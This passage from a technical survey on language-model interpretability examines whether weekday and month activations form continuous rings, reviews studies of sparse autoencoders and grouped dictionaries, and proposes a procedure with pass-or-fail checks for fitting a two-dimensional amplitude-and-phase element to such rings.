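The researchers then intervened on the model's activations to test whether the small shift matters. Given "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the model assigns probabilities to hours, from which they calculated an average predicted time. Moving the activation halfway along the ring to a neighbouring day changed this time by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. Moving it the same distance outside the ring, in the direction that separates "early" from "late", changed the time by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other. The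 model thus has a usable representation of time of day that is separate from the angle on the weekday ring. This is stronger evidence than the sensitivity map because the researchers knew which behaviour should change, and a matched edit did change it.

### Uncertainty reduces the radius

The space between two days could instead represent doubt about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." For every pair of days, they varied the wording in five steps, from certainty about one day to certainty about the other.

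Most activations stayed near the spoke of one of the two days, but they moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. At an even split, their average radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than at full certainty, and their angular distance from the nearest spoke was 0.22 days, up from 0.19. When the sentence favoured the other day, 76 to 95 per cent of the activations lay along that day's spoke.

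Averaging the vectors for the two days would have given a different result. The average of two neighbouring days has an angle halfway between theirs and a radius 10 per cent smaller. The radius would shrink by 38 per cent for days two apart and by 78 per cent for days three apart. In the measurements, the shrinkage was similar across pairs and the activations didn't collect at the midpoint. A plot of averages alone could still have suggested a cluster there, because the mean of two separate clusters falls between them.

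Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and stated odds, gave the same pattern. The pattern is clearest for days two or three apart, because the spokes of neighbouring days are too close together for the clusters to separate well. Doubt lowers the amplitude, while the phase mostly matches one of the two days.

### Context moves the whole ring

Written templates might fail to produce intermediate activations, so Gupta and colleagues also searched natural text. They took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and projected the rest onto it.

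The activations at first looked like a filled disc. Those for the same day lay a root-mean-square distance of 0.65 ring radii from their centre, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. The researchers then replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven separate clusters appeared. The preceding text had mainly shifted all seven days together. It had sometimes also changed the size of the ring, but had hardly rotated it.

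If the context shifts an activation sideways by 0.65 radii, its angle measured from the usual centre of the ring changes by 33 degrees. The border with the next day is only about 26 degrees away, so the phase can give the wrong day. The phase is reliable only if the centre moves with the context, or if another part of the dictionary accounts for the shift first.

The search covered only day-name tokens, so it would have missed words like "weekend", which Engels and colleagues found between two days in Mistral. Such words are also consistent with the idea of separate states, if each is an additional state.

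Gupta and colleagues claim only that movement along the circle has no continuous meaning, not that the circular arrangement is an illusion. They list several limits. The points between days depend on the curve they fitted, although they built it the same way as Wurgaft and colleagues. Researchers don't yet know what causes low-sensitivity regions, or how reliably these regions mark natural activations. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might give a different result.

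### Does the model use the circle to add?

A model could do arithmetic by rotation even if the states on its circle are separate points. Small networks trained only on modular addition do calculate with angles, and Engels and colleagues suspected that Mistral does something similar. They removed everything that the starting day and the number of days could explain separately, and found a clear circle for the answer at layer 25.

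Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 8B and found a different method. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary addition, and later converts 14 to February.

They located the addition with a method that learns which small subspace of the activation stores a given variable. If a subspace holds the starting month, copying its contents from one question to another should replace that month and nothing else. For example, copying October from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Such swaps worked in over 95 per cent of cases just before layer 18's MLP, the block of neurons that processes each token separately. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and the answer could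 be swapped instead. Ordinary addition problems showed the same change at the same layer.

The most direct evidence comes from swaps between the two kinds of problem:

- Copying the result of "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February", about as often as it answers month questions correctly without any edit.
- Copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60 per cent of these swaps gave the predicted sum, counting the answers that were 100 too high.
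- Sums of 3 and 15, which both correspond to March, gave different numbers.

If the model had already rotated a phase on a twelve-month circle, 3 and 15 would have been the same point. When the model got a month question wrong, the swap still revealed the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. For "twenty months after October", for instance, the model had computed 30 but failed to convert it to a month.

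Feucht and colleagues also looked for a circle directly. At the token naming the starting day or month, they found one across many layers. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they found no circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Its absence from earlier layers is weaker evidence than the swaps, because their probe covered only the five leading principal components. Engels and colleagues had found the answer's circle in Mistral only after removing other information that hid it.

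The model does use circles for the addition itself, but these circles represent numbers. It encodes a sum $n$ by its angle $2\pi n/T$ on several circles, with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not 7 or 12. For example, the sum 14 is at 144 degrees on the circle of period 10 and at 288 degrees on the circle of period 5. The researchers could steer the model's answers to questions about weekdays, months and hours with probes trained only on addition, but they had to set the radius to ten times its natural size, which suggests that the model also relies on other information.

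Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of its MLP neurons, perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the layer's other MLP neurons reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons are grouped by period, and each group produces a vector that points to the sum's angle. These number circles are a clearer example of computing with phase than the weekday ring.

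The findings are compatible with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the day at its own token in early layers, before the model had started to add. Their experiment shows that the model reads the day from that circle, but it doesn't show that the model adds by rotating the circle. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28, where the model has already converted the sum to a day. In Llama 3.1 8B, a weekday circle therefore appears at the input and again at the output, with base-10 addition in between. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may work differently. They also studied only questions that count forwards, and did not find out how the model converts 14 to February.

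### Why a circle forms

The way people write about the days of the week could lead a model to arrange them in a circle, even if it never needs to rotate anything. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes such shapes to symmetries in the statistics of text.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the similarity of two days in text depends only on how far apart they are in the week. Let it be 1 for the same day, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. If a model gives each day a vector so that the inner products match these numbers, the differences between days fall into the three planes of a seven-day cycle. The strength of the $k$-th plane is

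$$\lambda_k=1+2\left(0.5\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}+0.2\cos\tfrac{4\pi k}{7}+0.1\cos\tfrac{6\pi k}{7}\right)$$

which gives 1.35, 0.54 and 0.30. The first plane therefore contains 62 per cent of the variation between days, compared with a third for seven perpendicular vectors, and in it the days form a circle in calendar order. Nothing in the calculation involves time between days, or arithmetic. It needs only neighbouring days to occur in more similar contexts than distant ones.

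The usual theory of superposition assumes that features are sparse and uncorrelated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to compress lists of words that occur together in internet text. With these realistic correlations, related features formed clusters and cyclic arrangements, more so when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Seven separate one-dimensional features, one for each day, could therefore form a ring. A dictionary with one two-dimensional element for the ring would describe it compactly, but the model might still use the days as seven features.

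Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a more general theory relating the shape of a set of activations to distances within the underlying concept. Applying it to weekdays requires choosing whether the concept is a continuous week or a set of seven days with cyclic similarities. Both can have the same distances between the named days, so those distances can't distinguish them.

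Training statistics may not explain every such shape. Wurgaft and colleagues also assigned arbitrary words to a 5 by 5 grid and gave a language model long sequences of these words, generated by random steps on the grid. The model's activations came to reflect the grid, and distances along the fitted surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs. The words are not related this way in ordinary text, so the model must have built this arrangement from the prompt.

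## Fitting a two-dimensional element to weekday and month activations

A complex element could describe the weekday ring if two vectors replaced its two image patterns. How well this works depends on which properties weekdays share with moving edges.

### The movie model, term by term

| Movie model | Language model |
|---|---|
| patch of brightness values | activation at one layer and one token |
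| two patterns, the real and imaginary parts | two vectors that span the plane of the ring |
| amplitude: how strongly an edge is present | how strongly the activation represents a weekday |
| phase: where the edge is | which day it is |
| other elements | features of the surrounding text |
| next frame | no counterpart in ordinary text |

With one weekday element among many scalar latents, the model of an activation $h$ is

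$$h=b+\sum_j z_j d_j+c\,m+a\,(\cos\phi\;p+\sin\phi\;q)+n$$

- $b$ is a constant vector, and $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the coefficient and direction of the $j$-th scalar latent.
- $m$ is a direction that all seven days share, and $c$ is its coefficient.
- $p$ and $q$ are the two parts of the weekday element, with amplitude $a$ and phase $\phi$.
- $n$ is whatever remains.

The movie model has no term like $c\,m$ and doesn't need one, because a bright bar and a dark bar are exact opposites. Monday and Thursday are on nearly opposite sides of the ring, but both are weekdays, and their activations have much in common. An element made only of $p$ and $q$ can't represent this common part. Giving $m$ its own coefficient also lets the amplitude fall when a sentence clearly mentions a weekday but doesn't make clear which one.

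The plane and the shared amplitude carry over from the movie model without difficulty. Three other properties of moving edges may not.

Weekdays have only seven phases, whereas an edge can stop anywhere in an element's window, but this doesn't prevent the fit. Over seven evenly spaced phases, $\cos^2\phi$ and $\sin^2\phi$ both average one half and their cross term averages zero, exactly as on a full circle, so training should develop both parts of the element equally. Having only seven phases does weaken the argument for using a plane at all.

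Text also has no frames, so the penalty on changes in amplitude can be applied only if a researcher constructs pairs of sentences. Finally, the coefficients of film patches scatter around zero because bright and dark contrasts are about equally common, whereas the centre of the weekday ring moves with the context.

### The cost of covering a circle with scalar latents

A standard SAE can represent a circle by spreading latents around it. Suppose $N$ latents point in evenly spaced directions and only one is active at a time. The hardest point to represent lies halfway between two directions, at an angle of $\pi/N$ from each. The best single coefficient leaves a relative error of $\sin(\pi/N)$, which is 0.43 for seven latents and 0.26 for twelve. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 63 latents. If coefficients could be negative, each direction would also cover its opposite, and 32 latents would be enough.

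Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this result. For a feature that fills $d$ dimensions, with at most $k$ active latents and $k<d$, the number of directions needed is at least proportional to

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the length of the feature's vector and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. For a circle and one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number of directions.

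The proof assumes that the feature takes every direction within some cone. Seven separate weekdays don't satisfy this, and seven latents reproduce them exactly with one active at a time. Sparsity alone therefore gives no reason to prefer a plane. A plane needs two vectors instead of seven for weekdays or twelve for months, but this reduction is negligible in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents.

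The plane can also be less accurate than seven latents. The averages for the seven days can differ from one another in up to six dimensions, and one complex element covers only two. In the earlier calculation based on text similarities, the first plane captured 62 per cent of the variation between days, while seven latents would capture all of it.

The bound also disappears when $k\geq d$, and SAEs usually allow dozens of active latents. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore give a second argument, based on the absolute-value penalty. In the worked example from the movie model, the projection has length 5 and the penalty weight is 2. If the projection lies midway between two perpendicular latents, the loss (squared error plus penalty) is 12.1. Adding a third latent that points at the projection reduces the loss to 9, even though the first two could already represent that direction. Any new direction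 in the plane lowers the loss averaged over a full circle.

The penalty on a complex element is 9 at every phase, so it doesn't favour such a split. But the penalty on seven latents, each pointing at one day, is also 9 for every weekday, so the two descriptions are again tied unless the activations fill the arcs. The argument also doesn't apply to SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients instead of penalising their sum.

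Splitting was mild for low-dimensional features in Dalili and Mahdavi's test on artificial data, where each activation was a sum of four features from known subspaces. An SAE with 64 active latents used about 2 latents for a one-dimensional feature, 8 for a four-dimensional one and 32 for a 16-dimensional one, or two per dimension. With only 32 active latents, the count for 16-dimensional features rose to 647 and the reconstruction was poor. A weekday plane has two dimensions, so it is at the mild end of this range.

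### What trained autoencoders do with a ring

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how SAEs represent curved sets of activations such as the weekday ring. They distinguish three outcomes:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents is active for every value of the concept, and together its directions span the whole shape.
- In shattering, each latent responds to its own part of the shape, and few are active together.
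- In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape.

They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens, and analysed only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each concept they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Averaged over concepts and SAE types, the explained variance levelled off only after they had added far more latents than the shape had dimensions, which they classify as dilution.

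For weekdays, they sampled points in the space of the first three principal components and coloured each point by its most active latent. The latents were selective for individual days. SAEs that keep only the largest coefficients divided the space by angle, while those with an absolute-value penalty divided it along straight boundaries.

Bhalla and colleagues interpret such latents as tiles on a continuous shape, but seven separate states would also produce one latent per day. Retraining could help distinguish these explanations. When Engels and colleagues spread points evenly around an artificial circle, the learned directions also spread around it, with no natural choice of positions. Latents should therefore settle at different angles in each training run if the ring is continuous, but return to the same seven angles if most activations lie near seven points.

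It is also unclear how to tell which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped them by the cosine similarity of their directions. If the days are evenly spaced on a ring, the similarity within its plane is 0.62 for latents one day apart but −0.90 for latents three days apart, so this method groups neighbouring days but separates days on opposite sides of the ring. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents promotes or suppresses joint activity after accounting for all the other latents. Latents for different days should suppress each other.

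In a comparison of five measures, the Ising couplings and the conditional probability of joint activity grouped latents most cleanly, while cosine similarity failed to group them. The comparison used only nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, and cosine similarity did find weekdays in two other models. Mutual suppression isn't evidence of a ring, because any seven mutually exclusive names would show it, whatever their order.

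### Switching on groups of vectors

Dalili and Mahdavi change the unit of the dictionary itself. Their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, or SASA, arranges its vectors in groups of equal width and switches whole groups on or off:

1. The encoder computes one coefficient for each vector in a group. These coefficients can be negative.
2. It calculates the length of each group's list of coefficients.
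3. It keeps the groups with the greatest lengths and sets all the others to zero.

With groups of two, the length would be an amplitude and the angle would be a phase if the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Dalili and Mahdavi don't require the vectors to meet these conditions, and they don't use the angle. Searches of arXiv have so far found no dictionary with explicit amplitudes and phases trained on language-model activations, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest match was *Sparse, complex-valued representations of natural sounds*, the study of speech described earlier.

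SASA's training objective adds a penalty on the sum of the singular values of each group's reconstruction map. A map that copies a plane exactly has a sum of 2, and one that copies a single direction has a sum of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, with a small penalty and one active group, every optimal solution assigns the whole feature to one group. They assume that only one feature is present and that its values are spread uniformly over a sphere in its subspace. Any portion of those values still varies in every dimension of the subspace, so splitting them between groups repeats the penalty for the same dimensions in each group.

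Monday alone varies in only one dimension, so this step fails for separate days, but a direct count still favours one group. Copying a plane once adds 2 units to the penalty, while seven groups with one day each would add 7. If the days were seven perpendicular vectors, one wide group and seven narrow ones would both add 7. The penalty is therefore lower for a shared group whenever the days occupy fewer dimensions than there are days. This reflects a preference for a smaller dictionary and isn't evidence that the language model treats the days as one variable.

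Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that learning a subspace can take less data than learning many separate directions, but their bounds don't show this for a circle. At 95 per cent confidence, about 2.5 million examples are enough to learn the plane with an error of 5 per cent when activations have 4,096 entries, while seeing at least one example for each of 32 directions takes at least about 200. The first number is a cautious guarantee and the second a minimum, so they can't be compared directly. The predicted saving applies to features with many dimensions, where the number of directions grows much faster.

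### Results for groups of vectors

In the main comparison, on layer 7 of GPT-2, every dictionary had 24,576 vectors and about 120 active coefficients per token. SASA used groups of six. The tests covered ten families of words, including weekdays, months, countries and colours:

- Absorption occurs when the units that normally represent a feature fall silent and others represent it instead. Averaged over the families, it was 24 per cent for SASA and 46 per cent for the best standard SAE.
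- To identify the individual word, such as Tuesday, a classifier used one group of six or up to six latents. It was 86 per cent accurate with SASA and 69 per cent with the best standard SAE.
- Reconstruction was worse. Dalili and Mahdavi replaced the activations with their reconstructions and scored the model's text predictions, with 100 per cent for the original activations and 0 for activations set to zero. SASA scored 98.7 per cent and the standard SAEs 99.6 to 99.7, so SASA lost roughly three to four times as much.

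They also varied the group width in smaller dictionaries of 12,288 vectors, again with 120 active coefficients. Groups of two are the closest test so far of a dictionary whose elements are planes. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy for individual words when it could use up to 24 vectors.

| Dictionary | Prediction score | Family absorption | Individual word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE (TopK) | 99.5% | 49.7% | 84.4% |
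| Groups of two | 99.0% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| Groups of four | 98.8% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| Groups of six | 98.5% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| Groups of eight | 98.4% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

Groups of two made the individual word easier to read than scalar latents did, but lowered the prediction score by half a percentage point. Absorption fell only in groups wider than two. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, which counts a whole group as one unit and so gives wider groups more vectors per unit. The figures are averages over ten families, so the results for weekdays may be better or worse.

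The month result comes from layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with groups of eight. Dalili and Mahdavi selected the units that responded to month names but rarely to other words, which gave 8 SASA groups and 77 latents from the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained. Two of the selected groups contributed most at some point on the month ring, and they accounted for 67 per cent of the activity of all the selected groups. Twelve of the selected latents did so, with 28 per cent of the latents' activity. In the more important of the two groups, the average codes for the twelve months formed a ring in calendar order.

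These percentages make the difference look larger than it is, because two groups of eight contain 16 vectors, compared with twelve latents. If all the selected units had been equally active, the two groups would have had 25 per cent of the activity and the twelve latents 16 per cent. The dictionaries also differed in size, training data and number of active coefficients. The result still shows that a learned group can keep the months together in order, but a group of eight vectors can span up to eight dimensions, while a plane has only two.

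Groups can also merge several concepts, as with one group of six in GPT-2 that responds to days, months, years and seasons. Dalili and Mahdavi display its months as a circle by fitting a linear map from each month's average code to one of twelve points placed around a circle in calendar order. Even random codes would explain about 55 per cent of the variation in the target points, because the fit uses six coordinates for only twelve months.

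Their main interventions changed the equivalent of amplitude. They gave Mistral prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and removed the weekday group's subspace from the activation at the first "Monday". The total probability of all weekday names as the next word fell from 90 to 45 per cent, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the group's average weekday vector to an unrelated noun raised the total from 5 to as much as 82 per cent. A test of phase would have to rotate the code from Monday to Tuesday and check whether Tuesday became more likely than Monday. They also report that moving raw activations around the ring changes which days or months the model predicts, but that doesn't test the learned groups.

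### When the centre moves

An angle depends on the centre it is measured from. On a ring of radius 1, Monday might be at (1, 0) and Tuesday at 51 degrees. If the context shifts the activation for Monday by (−0.3, 0.6), it moves to (0.7, 0.6), which is at 41 degrees and closer to Tuesday.

A shift of $s$ radii changes the phase by at most $\arcsin s$. Half the gap between weekdays is 25.7 degrees, so a shift of 0.44 radii can lead to the wrong day. For months, half the gap is 15 degrees, and a shift of 0.26 radii is enough.

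The scatter in natural text exceeds both limits. Gupta and colleagues measured a scatter of 0.65 radii. If it were Gaussian and equal in all directions, the phase would give the wrong day for about a third of tokens. After they subtracted the average of each context's seven versions, 0.23 radii of scatter remained, and under the same assumptions the phase would give the wrong day for under 1 per cent of tokens.

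This correction works because the preceding text is identical in all seven versions, so whatever it adds to the activation cancels in the subtraction. However, the language model must process every excerpt seven times, and the researcher has to know in advance that the token is a weekday. Matched contexts are therefore useful for measuring a ring, but a dictionary has to work on ordinary text, where other elements must account for the shift.

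Using different vectors to read the phase and to rebuild the activation can avoid the subtraction. Suppose the context moves an activation by 0.65 along $p$ and by 2 along $r$, a direction in which activations don't vary between days. Projecting onto $p$ gives an error of 0.65. Reading with $p-0.325\,r$ gives an error of 0.65 − 0.325 × 2 = 0 and still picks up the whole weekday signal. This works only if the shift has a part outside the weekday plane from which its size can be estimated.

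Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives a method that learns both sets of vectors from labelled examples. It assumes that an activation is the sum of a part that depends on the concept and a part that depends on everything else, and that these vary independently. The method has two stages:

1. It searches for a function of the concept's value that a linear readout of the activation can predict as accurately as possible. It then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This gives the reading vectors.
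2. It fits the activation to each of these functions by linear regression. This gives the directions in which the activation moves as the concept changes.

For fixed penalty weights, the solution comes from solving an eigenvalue problem. Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and of 17,381 places in the United States. After a rotation that made them easier to interpret, the leading five functions of time roughly separated the decades. The functions of place separated many of the states. Moving activations along the fitted time curve also changed the release years that the model gave for well-known works. The time curve extends well beyond a plane, so we can't assume that two dimensions are enough.

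Modell didn't fit weekdays, and the method would need some changes for them. Days and contexts aren't independent in natural text (church services are mostly on Sundays, for example), but using matched versions of each text that differ only in the day makes them independent. The default penalty should also be switched off, because it favours functions that change gradually and so would build in the calendar order.

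The ranking of the functions wouldn't be informative either. Gupta and colleagues could read the day almost perfectly from the activation at the weekday token, even in the earliest layers, so all six independent functions of the day would probably be almost perfectly predictable there, whether or not the days form a ring. The lengths of the directions from the second stage are more useful, because only two would be sizeable for a flat ring, while all six would be equal for seven perpendicular vectors.

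### A proposed fitting procedure

The following procedure is a proposal that combines steps from these studies with the objective used for movies.

1. Collect excerpts that end in a weekday and make the seven versions of each. Record the activation at the weekday itself. Gupta and colleagues found that the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its radius at later tokens. For months, make twelve versions, and use "March" and "May" only where they are dates, as Dalili and Mahdavi did. Set some documents aside for testing.
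2. Choose a layer at which the model still uses the activation at the weekday token. When Gupta and colleagues changed the day there in arithmetic questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22.
3. Subtract each context's average, then average the results for each day and take the two leading principal components, without using the calendar order. These two directions are a first estimate of $p$ and $q$. Record the share of the variation they hold. For seven perpendicular vectors of equal length it would be a third.
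4. Train a dictionary of scalar latents plus at least one pair on ordinary text. Run it once starting from the estimated plane and once from random vectors. Only the second run tests whether training can find the ring by itself.
5. Check that the pair traces a circle and not an ellipse, then rotate it so that Monday is at 0 degrees and choose the sign so that Tuesday has a positive phase.

For step 4, the proposed training cost is

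$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda_s\Big(a+c+\sum_j z_j\Big)+\lambda_t\,(a-a')^2$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. The last term applies only to constructed pairs of sentences that are identical except that one names the next day, such as "The shop opens on Monday" and "The shop opens on Tuesday". The amplitudes for the two sentences are $a$ and $a'$. These pairs are a proposed substitute for successive frames.

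As in the movie model, the extra term leaves the phase free. Methods that predict the second member of a pair from the first would impose a rotation, even on days stored in perpendicular directions. Pairing neighbouring days may still favour planes in which neighbours have similar amplitudes, so a control run should pair days at random. If the calendar order appears only with neighbouring pairs, it probably comes from the pairing. If no ring appears without the extra term, the result resembles the one for speech, where a penalty produced pairs that plain training rarely found.

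### Pass-or-fail checks

The thresholds in the table are also proposals. A researcher should fix them before looking at the test documents.

| Check | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Other words | the amplitude exceeds its threshold on at least 95% of weekday tokens and under 1% of all others |
| Calendar order | the average phases of the seven days follow the calendar, although training never used it |
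| New contexts | in unseen documents, the phase gives the right day at least 95% of the time, without matched versions |
| Intervention | turning the phase by one day makes the model favour the next day, and equally large changes elsewhere don't |
| Scalar latents | the element does at least as well as scalar latents in a dictionary of equal size |
| Arcs | phases between two days have intermediate meanings that the model uses |

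The other words should include month names, "weekend" and ordinary capitalised words. An element that responds to all time expressions, as the GPT-2 group did, would fail the first check even if it arranged the weekdays in a perfect ring.

The days can be ordered around a circle in only 360 ways, so a researcher who inspects hundreds of candidate pairs can expect one or two to match the calendar order by chance. Repeating the fit in another layer or model guards against this.

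The intervention should add the difference between the new and old points on the ring and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, to preserve the context's contribution. Turning the phase by one day moves the activation by 0.87 times the ring's radius, and the control edits should have the same length. The measurement has to compare the probability of Monday with that of Tuesday, because the total probability of all weekdays can change without any change in phase.

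Dictionaries of equal size have the same number of vectors and the same number of active coefficients, with a pair counted as two. The comparison should measure how well each dictionary reconstructs unseen activations and how accurately a classifier can identify the day from a fixed number of coefficients. The pair should easily outperform two scalar latents. It may reconstruct activations less well than seven scalar latents, because the days also differ outside the plane. The plane may then still be a convenient summary of the cyclic order, but it wouldn't be the better dictionary.

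The arcs between days need a separate test, because seven isolated states could pass all the other checks. The first part is to rotate the phase gradually in an early layer and see whether the model's later activations and answers also change gradually. The second is to look for inputs whose phases naturally fall between two days and whose meanings are also intermediate. Existing results suggest that weekdays would fail both parts.

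A failure is easier to interpret if the same test can succeed on another concept. Colour is a good candidate because a hue can have any value between red and yellow. Bhalla and colleagues found that colours in Llama 3.1 8B lie on a curved surface with hue running around it, and that steering between colours changed the model's outputs smoothly. Nobody has yet applied the early-layer test that weekdays failed to this colour steering.
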